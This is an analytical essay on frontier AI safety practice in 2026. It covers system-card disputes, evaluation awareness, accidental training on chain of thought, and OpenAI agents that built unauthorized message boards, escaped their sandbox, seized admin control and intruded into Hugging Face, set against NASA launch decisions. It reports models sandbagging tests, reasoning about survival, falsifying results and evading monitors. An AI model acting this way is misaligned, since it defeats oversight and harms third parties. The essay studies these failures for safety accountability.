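Reports on the flagship models of 2026 were more punctual. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on launch day, and Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview even though few people could use the model. SB 53 may have helped, since it now requires large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. Google's timing is harder to judge. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google announced on 30 September that the model would be "rolling out soon". It published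 its safety account, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October, which was late only if outside users already had the model by then.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A system card published on time can still raise doubts about whether a company followed its own rules. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke SB 53, California's AI safety law, by departing from its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

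OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, the company judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

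The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) contains evidence for both sides. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the model kept making progress through many steps, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But improvement doesn't prove that a model has crossed a threshold, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate set run by the security company Irregular.

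Whichever reading of the requirement is right, OpenAI chose a bad time to settle on one, because it did so in the same document that reported on a release that depended on that reading. If its staff had always understood the clause that way, a record from before they saw the model's test results would show it. If no such record exists, the change looks more like drift or a deliberate choice. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

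In July 2026, Calvin made a similar complaint about the framework's top level, telling Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using only internally appeared to meet the definition of critical cybersecurity ability. The framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue.

### What replaced the tests that models passed

To rule out a dangerous ability, a company usually picks a task that any model with the ability should be able to do. If the model tries and fails, the ability is probably absent. If it succeeds, the company learns much less, since the task may be easier than causing real harm. In that case, developers have variously looked for a harder test, assumed that the danger is present, and relied on less exact evidence.

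| Danger | Earlier evidence against it | What changed | Later decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research (Anthropic) | Models failed a set of research tasks | Recent models passed | Ruled out by staff judgement, supported by a survey |
| Serious cyberattacks (OpenAI) | Models fell short on at least one of three tests | GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three | Assumed present; safeguards applied |
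| Long-range autonomy (OpenAI) | No definitive test | The answer began to matter for safeguards | Ruled out by indirect tests and internal experts |
| AI self-improvement (OpenAI) | Two tests based on the company's own engineering work | GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor | Ruled out by the same tests |

Anthropic's evidence on automated research has weakened the most. Its earlier cards reported tasks such as speeding up a program, with thresholds expressed in hours of skilled work. A 300-fold speedup, for example, counted as 40 hours, and Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer provided evidence that a model was below the danger level, and kept them only to compare models.

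Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. The company suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions this time.

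Such a survey is weak evidence. With one "yes" out of 18, the share among similar employees could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 27 percent. Asking more people would narrow that range but would not fix the problem of people understanding the question differently. Follow-up conversations can clear up misunderstandings, but they will bias the result if the company questions only the people who gave alarming answers.

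Anthropic relied mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The officer observed employees' work and concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing research staff. The company published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished improving a program, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement.

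Anthropic also reasoned that if its models' overall abilities were not improving faster than before, AI could not be speeding up the company's research very much. Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic investigated and concluded that other factors explained them.

The officer's conclusion may well be correct, since people who use a model every day notice weaknesses that tests miss. But outsiders cannot check it, and everyone involved works for Anthropic, which wants to use and sell the model. Anthropic acknowledged that it held the conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model" and that its assessments increasingly depended on subjective judgement.

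OpenAI handled the cybersecurity tests more cautiously. The three tests measured whether a model could find and exploit weaknesses, do so consistently, and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the high level but applied the safeguards anyway. OpenAI had also been adding scenarios to the network test and running older models on them, so that readers could compare models on the same scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 percent of the scenarios, and its predecessor completed 53 percent.

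In the same release, OpenAI responded to uncertainty about cyberattacks with more safeguards. It was also unable to measure autonomy well, but it concluded that the model lacked this ability and applied fewer safeguards.

Developers still have hard tests for some dangers. One of OpenAI's tests for self-improvement consists of 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day, and GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on them than its predecessor. Anthropic tested for novel biological weapons by having biology PhDs plan an attack scenario with Mythos Preview's help, and every plan had at least one critical flaw.

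A model's failure on a capability test is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability if it may have deliberately underperformed. Apollo Research, a safety lab, examined GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI and found that the model sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release.

### Models that recognize tests

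The same problem affects tests of behaviour. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. Anthropic has reported signs that its models recognize tests across several releases. Its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 (2025) discussed "scattered instances" of the model showing awareness of its situation. By April 2026, Anthropic had tools for reading some of a model's internal activity. In about 29 percent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, it found signs that Mythos Preview was considering whether it was being tested, often without mentioning this in writing.

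Anthropic had not used the method on earlier models, so it is impossible to tell from that figure whether the problem had grown. Written comments about being tested are easier to compare. Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more of them than Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings. Anthropic attributed most of the rise to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 again described the rates as significant, as they had been for Claude Opus 4.8.

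If Mythos Preview never misbehaved in the 29 percent of transcripts and behaved normally in the rest, its true rate of misbehaviour would be about 1.4 times the measured rate. An error of that size would be tolerable for common faults, but the error could be far larger for the behaviour that matters most, because models comment on being tested mainly in the most extreme scenarios.

Models that recognize a test do not always behave better. OpenAI describes models that correctly conclude they are in a safety test but wrongly guess that the test rewards obeying every instruction. It also found that some models' reasoning about tests and rewards was so elaborate that researchers couldn't tell whether the models believed they were being tested.

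A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real environment for a simulation, which can cause real damage. In one of several incidents during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. It wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic noted that it had described milder forms of this behaviour in earlier system cards. Those descriptions had not led to precautions strong enough to keep the test off the public internet.

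Repeated findings of test awareness led to better measurement. Anthropic began suppressing the internal signs of test awareness to see whether behaviour changed, and included this in the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. The weapons risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance. Test awareness is now a routine topic in system cards, but developers have not fixed the problem, and none of these companies has announced a delay because of it.

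Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. It had called this risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" for Mythos Preview. After the cybersecurity incidents, it changed "very low" to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This is the opposite of drift, since Anthropic rated the risk higher in response to the incidents. However, a rating works as a standard only if some level of risk would stop a release.

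### Training on written reasoning

Frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch plans to cheat or deceive. Training rewards a model for good results. If the scoring also covers the written reasoning, the model can learn to leave such plans out of the text and still carry them out. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning out of the scoring.

Anthropic has failed to do so at least three times, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning.)

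- **Claude Opus 4.** Training exposed the reasoning to the scoring, apparently because the company had not decided clearly whether to avoid this.
- **Claude Opus 4.6.** A technical error exposed less than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training.
- **Claude Mythos Preview.** A separate error exposed about 8 percent of training episodes. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody had noticed it for a long time.

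Redwood Research thinks the first technical error should have prompted a wider search, and estimates that a few hours of work would have found the second while Anthropic was training Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It suggested inspecting 100 random examples of what the scoring system received. If 8 percent were faulty, the chance of finding at least one would have been 99.98 percent. The same check would have had only about a 1 percent chance of finding the smaller error, at a rate of 0.01 percent. Anthropic would have needed to inspect about 30,000 examples for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

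The timing partly excuses Anthropic. Employees were using an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, the same month the company released Opus 4.6, so much of the training may have been finished before anyone could apply the lesson. Opus 4's problem was older, but it arose because a rule was unclear, not because anyone broke a clear rule.

In a small Google training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the model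 mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

Suppose the model cheated 100 times in a set of tasks at the start, and that actual cheating rose by the same 26 percent, to 126. Someone reading the reasoning would have found 89 cases at the start and about 80 at the end, so cheating would have seemed to fall.

Dragan and Popa cited the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic mainly responded to its errors by disclosing them. It reported the larger error after it had released Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The system card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long. Its summary of key findings mentions "an incident" that could have influenced the model's reasoning and refers readers to another document for details.

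Redwood Research thanks Anthropic for reporting these errors and doesn't consider them representative of its safety work, because Anthropic relied little on its models' written reasoning to argue that they were safe. But the errors affect what can be concluded from later models' reasoning. If Anthropic trains a successor on an affected model's text, the successor may learn to leave things out of its reasoning too.

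### Precautions and restricted releases

There is also good evidence of growing caution. System cards have become much longer and more informative. In May 2025, the system card for Claude Opus 4 included Anthropic's first detailed assessment of whether a model had harmful tendencies of its own. A year later, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. At NASA, by contrast, the amount of evidence shrank as it moved up toward the people who approved the launch.

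A full card can also correct the impression that a short announcement gives. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the card, it added that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was a reasonable comparison, but the announcement left out that an earlier model had done better.

Developers have also applied safeguards before they were sure a model needed them. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI for ChatGPT agent, both in 2025. Google took precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after finding that the model might have reached an early-warning threshold for helping to make weapons, although it was still studying the risk. OpenAI extended the practice to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex. These decisions are hard to reconcile with simple decline, because the companies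 acted without proof of danger, whereas NASA's engineers had to prove that a flight was unsafe.

The release of Mythos Preview was the clearest departure from routine. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that maintain important software, to be used for defensive work. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer initially kept from the public altogether.

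OpenAI made a different choice that same month and released a version of GPT-5.5 to the public, although the model was nearly as good at cyberattacks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI relied on safeguards that refuse dangerous requests from anyone it hasn't vetted. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for those safeguards, one that works for any request, after six hours of expert work.

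OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. However, the institute could not check that version properly before the release. The fix may have worked, and OpenAI could also watch for suspicious users and ban them. But when outside testers find a serious fault, the most useful thing they can do next is test the fix, and a developer that releases the model before then benefits much less from inviting them.

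In June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic relaxed its original restriction on its most capable models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company released Fable 5 to the public with extra layers of protection and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. The two models share one underlying model, so the public's safety now depended on those layers.

Releasing a model in stages gives a company time to strengthen its safeguards and learn from a small group of users. This practice is a lasting improvement only if the company sets the conditions for wider access in advance and keeps to them. Anthropic said its policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview, so it could have released the model to everyone without recording an exception.

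## The warnings OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI did not discover its role for about a week, but some of its staff had been seeing warning signs since late May. OpenAI described those signs in a technical report on 26 August.

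### From the first sighting to the intrusion

OpenAI runs many copies of a model at once, each with its own task and tools, and calls these copies agents. In many of its training runs and tests, agents were not supposed to contact one another or reach the internet. But in May, some began leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service that supplied them with software, and by 26 May some had reached the internet.

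Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team it was, whom the team told or what the team decided.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit flaws in software. They worked out that the agents were using the shared service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

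Heavy use by the agents knocked out the service late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. They then built a replacement, which also wiped the message board.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board later that day.

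Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, and it disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

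### How far the decisions fit Vaughan's cycle

The table pairs each decision with the closest of the five steps Vaughan found at NASA, which run from the first signal of danger to the launch.

| Date | What staff knew | Decision | Nearest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message board; agents had reached the internet | None on record | Signal of danger |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were using the board and moving through the network | Let the test continue | Review and acceptance, but only by staff on call |
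| 5–6 July | Agents had taken control of the shared service | Shut it down, block the known route, rebuild | Official acknowledgement and review |
| 7 July | Responders had fixed the known flaw | Restart the tests | Acceptance and "launch" |

The decision of 27 June best fits normalization of deviance. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, and responders found that they weren't, but the test continued. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack software, so the on-call staff may have let the test continue because they took hacking as a sign that it was working. Erosion similarly reassured NASA's engineers because they expected their stronger air test to cause it. But OpenAI hasn't published the on-call staff's reasons, so this explanation is a guess.

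The restart on 7 July resembles the way Mulloy closed the problem of the worst-damaged O-ring. In both cases, people found a specific cause, fixed it and resumed normal operations without explaining everything they had seen. OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator control, but didn't address what had led them to look for one. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

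The comparison fails on precedent, which is central to Vaughan's account. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that anyone cited the 27 June decision when approving the restart, or that the company had come to regard some contact between agents as tolerable. Its response on 5 July was also much stricter than its response on 27 June.

The OpenAI case was also shorter, with six weeks between the first sighting and the restart, whereas NASA flew with damaged seals for more than four years. OpenAI was deciding whether to continue a test, not whether to release a model, which probably made the decisions seem less serious. The company had focused its monitoring on training runs and on models its staff were using, which it considered riskier, and had not applied it to these tests.

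The clearest similarity is structural secrecy. OpenAI says the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for handling incidents on 5 July. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. Because nobody had explained the risk to these leaders, they could not have knowingly accepted it. Their situation is therefore closer to the damage on flights 51-D and 51-G, which was not discussed in any flight review, than to the formal acceptance of erosion in 1984.

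According to METR's report, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. This could change the assessment. The episode would look more like normalization of deviance if the researchers had known this at the time and regarded it as a harmless quirk, but not if they learned it during the investigation. The alert records from May and June, and the written approval for the restart, would probably show which happened.

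The models' behaviour, rather than the company's standard, had been changing gradually. During one training run, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for succeeding by forbidden means. OpenAI found these trends only when it reviewed the run's records after the intrusion.

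### Competing explanations

OpenAI accepts slightly different degrees of blame in its two accounts of 26 August. The technical report concludes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) changes "could" to "should" and acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated warnings contributed to the incident. OpenAI (2026) mentioned no warnings from May or June in its first statement, on 21 July, but its investigation had only just begun.

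OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier, caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. That may be fair for the attack on another company, but it is less convincing for the behaviour that led to it, because agents had contacted one another and reached the internet in May, and did both again within about a day of the restart.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) treat the intrusion as mainly a security failure. They argue that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the intrusion. They want standards for how AI companies are organized, so that staff use those methods. They also admit having been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and having paid too little attention to dangers that arise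 during testing.

OpenAI's analysis partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors with the benefit of hindsight. More importantly, an alarm went off on 27 June, and responders understood much of what was happening. A better alarm would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, so their point about organization is at least as important as their point about tools.

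METR and Redwood Research studied the agents rather than the staff, so they did not assess the missed warnings. But their findings show why a message board mattered, because the agents achieved things together that none could have managed alone. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the July board, and about 700 joined the attack.

The investigators also found that, contrary to a common account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check whether they had cheated. The agents had already worked out how to generate the correct answers within hours of finding one another. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained results that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the examples the investigators saw were small experiments.

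Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she personally considered the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Kapoor and Narayanan are less alarmed, noting that the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were poor at hiding their actions. Neither view changes the assessment of 27 June, because responders already had enough information to pause one test while they found out more.

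### What the outside investigators could not examine

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later, and they saw only one transcript from before the message board was wiped. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the subjects they had agreed not to cover, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

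No independent investigator has publicly checked OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and decided. The main sources for the May sighting, the advice of 27 June and the leaders' lack of knowledge are OpenAI's own documents.

Even within the permitted period, the investigators could not run the research model. For their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and they received a much fuller set only for the third. Jackson and Ford (2026) quote Greenblatt in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* as saying that the team's understanding "shifted greatly" on that last visit. The transcripts were so long that the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the analysis, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

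OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says that, except where noted in the report, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It says it worried that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

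Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders, but object that the company whose models escaped chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions the company gave the agents. METR says the instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw. State officials may be able to get more information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked it to preserve its records.

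### Pausing and restarting

OpenAI reacted far more strongly once it knew about the intrusion. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. It also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff then examined other research case by case before letting it resume. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

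In early July, OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about and restarted within two days. It now assumes that agents will find other flaws, so its new rules require several independent barriers. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power the monitored work requires.

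Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Unlike NASA's practice, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The 27 June alert was genuine, so the rule would have called for a pause, but only if OpenAI had classed the alert as serious enough. In late August the company was still developing its severity levels for alerts.

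These changes are the opposite of drift, because OpenAI tightened its standards after bad news and accepted a real setback. But it did not publish the results its models had to achieve before the large training run could restart. It said only that new safety and security requirements were in place, which outsiders cannot check.

OpenAI may also have changed who assessed these dangers while the work was under way. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, states that the company dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework, with a board committee above it.

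### The rating and release of Astra

The intrusion also delayed Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. In July, outside experts told Fortune that the models behind the attack might already have reached the framework's top level, Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, one level below Critical, and said the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was not involved in the attack. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model to be rated Critical.

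Neither document gives a rating for the research model that led the attack, so they do not fully answer the experts. A model can qualify as Critical by planning and carrying out new kinds of cyberattack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. OpenAI's technical report concludes that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The company could reply that the rating applies to a single model, whereas hundreds of agents cooperated in July and used passwords that people had left exposed online. But the wording is close enough that OpenAI should explain how and when it rated the research model.

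Astra was reportedly not involved, but on 19 July a different model from the same family used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator control of OpenAI's shared service. This was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the model's later training differed from Astra's.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause and partly to make sure the launch was safe. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after first saying it might be Critical. Much of the published evidence compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

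| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to break into decoy targets during the hardest ExploitGym tasks | 56% of tests | None |
| Refused forbidden hacking requests in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Reference level | About half as many |

The first result is the most relevant to the intrusion, but OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests. If OpenAI tried each of the 198 unsolved tasks once and saw no attempts, the 95 percent upper limit on the true rate would be about 1.5 percent. At that rate, 10,000 agents would make about 150 attempts, and a single agent started the main message board in July. Astra might also have recognized the decoys as a test.

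The other two results show improvement over a model that had taken part in the attack. Half as many flags as Sol could still be too many, and OpenAI published no figure for what would be acceptable. It did add more safeguards, including programs that block dangerous requests and a monitor that can stop an agent mid-task. OpenAI (2026) also made the results easier to follow over time by noting in a later revision of Astra's system card that it had updated some of the alignment tests, and by putting Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

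One of those layers is less dependable with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI disclosed this weakness and found no sign that Astra was more inclined to misbehave in ordinary use. But OpenAI had expanded this kind of monitoring in response to the intrusion, and it then released a model that was harder to monitor.

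OpenAI initially limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It told Fortune that it would widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", but it didn't give a measurable condition.

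## Running the release meeting

When OpenAI's leaders dealt with the July 2026 outage, they lacked evidence that some of their staff already had. At a release meeting, the person who decides should see such evidence and hear from the people worried by it. The meeting also needs a rule for handling incomplete evidence, because some will nearly always be missing. Two NASA decisions, 23 years apart, show how much this rule matters.

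### The burden of proof on 27 January 1986

Thiokol's engineers first raised the cold weather with NASA in a call at 5:45 p.m. the day before Challenger's launch. A longer call began at 8:45. Boisjoly explained that a cold O-ring would be harder and would seal more slowly, like "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". Someone asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get more data on how well the rings sprang back.

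Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break to confer, which lasted about 30 minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Without polling the engineers, four Thiokol managers then decided to recommend launch.

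Lund later explained to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Feynman pointed out that proving this was impossible. If Boisjoly had claimed proof that the cold would make every joint fail, he would have been wrong, because five of the six held. The lack of data below 53°F would have been enough to stop the launch if those who wanted to fly had carried the burden of proof.

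The NASA managers remembered the call differently. Hardy testified that anyone could speak and that the questioning was normal for a flight review. Mulloy cited two tests in which a ring had held pressure at 30°F, although in a test device rather than a real joint. Both men may have meant only to probe the argument, but nobody stated what standard of proof applied, and Lund assumed the wrong one.

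Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, had suggested telling Aldrich, who ran the Shuttle programme, about Thiokol's concerns. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided against it. At about 11:30 p.m. Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. The launch director later testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree recommendation.

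### The cracked valve on STS-119

In November 2008, controllers watching the launch of the space shuttle Endeavour noticed too much hydrogen flowing from one engine. A piece had broken off a valve that helps regulate pressure in the fuel tank, which had never happened in flight. A fragment that punctured a hydrogen line could destroy the shuttle. NASA had only 12 certified valves, and nobody had made new ones for years.

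The next flight, STS-119, was due to launch on 19 February 2009. Managers wanted it to fly before mid-March to avoid interfering with a Russian flight to the International Space Station. NASA's *Year in Knowledge 2010* (2013) describes in detail the three reviews that followed.

An early inspection with electron microscopes had found no cracks in the 11 flight valves examined. Engineers then polished an older valve and found cracks that the microscopes had missed. They could not polish the flight valves without invalidating their certification. At the first review, on 3 February, engineers said they could not estimate how likely another break was or what a fragment would do. Bill Gerstenmaier, who chaired the review, set out what he thought NASA needed to understand before flying.

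The second review, on 20 February, lasted nearly 14 hours. Some safety staff had wanted to postpone it because tests were still running. The Shuttle programme still recommended that NASA "Accept the risks as discussed and fly", Bergin (2009) reported at the time in *STS-119*. One chart listed some safety margins as "TBD". During the meeting an engineer, Gene Grush, learned by telephone that one set of impact tests had used particles that were too soft. He stood up and told more than a hundred people that his good results were no longer conservative.

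Near the end, Gerstenmaier described the problems a delay would cause for the space station and the flight schedule. A few participants took this as pressure to approve the launch. He then gave the groups 40 minutes to confer before polling them. The engineering and safety organizations said no, and he did not overrule them.

About a thousand people worked on the valve at the peak. One of them, Charles Bryson, showed that an electrical inspection method could find flaws without polishing. Others had dismissed the method because the probe was too large. Further tests suggested that a small crack was very unlikely to grow to failure in a single flight. The third review approved the launch on 6 March, and Discovery lifted off on 15 March and returned safely.

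NASA still did not fully know why the first valve had broken. *FRR clears STS-119 for March 11 launch, pending SRB resolution* (2009) quotes a memo recording dissent from people who disagreed with the plan and wanted to add a doubler, an extra layer of reinforcing metal. But the evidence now addressed the questions asked in February. The argument about crack growth covered one flight at a time, so NASA could not keep reusing it without inspecting the valves again.

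### How far one success can be generalized

The two groups faced similar schedule pressure, and both stopped to confer before deciding. In 1986, Thiokol's managers conferred with their engineers, overruled them and reported a single company position. In 2009, the chair asked each organization for its answer and treated missing evidence as a reason to wait. Joyce Seriale-Grush, the chief engineer for the orbiter, said afterwards that people had listened when her side said it was not ready. She added, "It didn't always used to be that way," a remark that *Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) also reports.

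But the procedure was only part of the difference. The broken valve was new and obviously abnormal, whereas managers had been accepting burned O-rings for two years. NASA had weeks to study the valve, but Thiokol had one evening. By 2009 NASA had lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, and everyone in the room knew what could happen if they ignored engineers. Both detailed accounts come from NASA's own training programme, which had an interest in a story about a process that worked. The safe flight doesn't prove that the delay was necessary, since the original valves might have held too.

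NASA's earlier reforms are also a reason for caution. Vaughan describes in *System Effects* how, after Challenger, NASA let engineers take part in every level of the Flight Readiness Review and brought astronauts into the final one. NASA still came to accept foam strikes like the one that destroyed Columbia in 2003.

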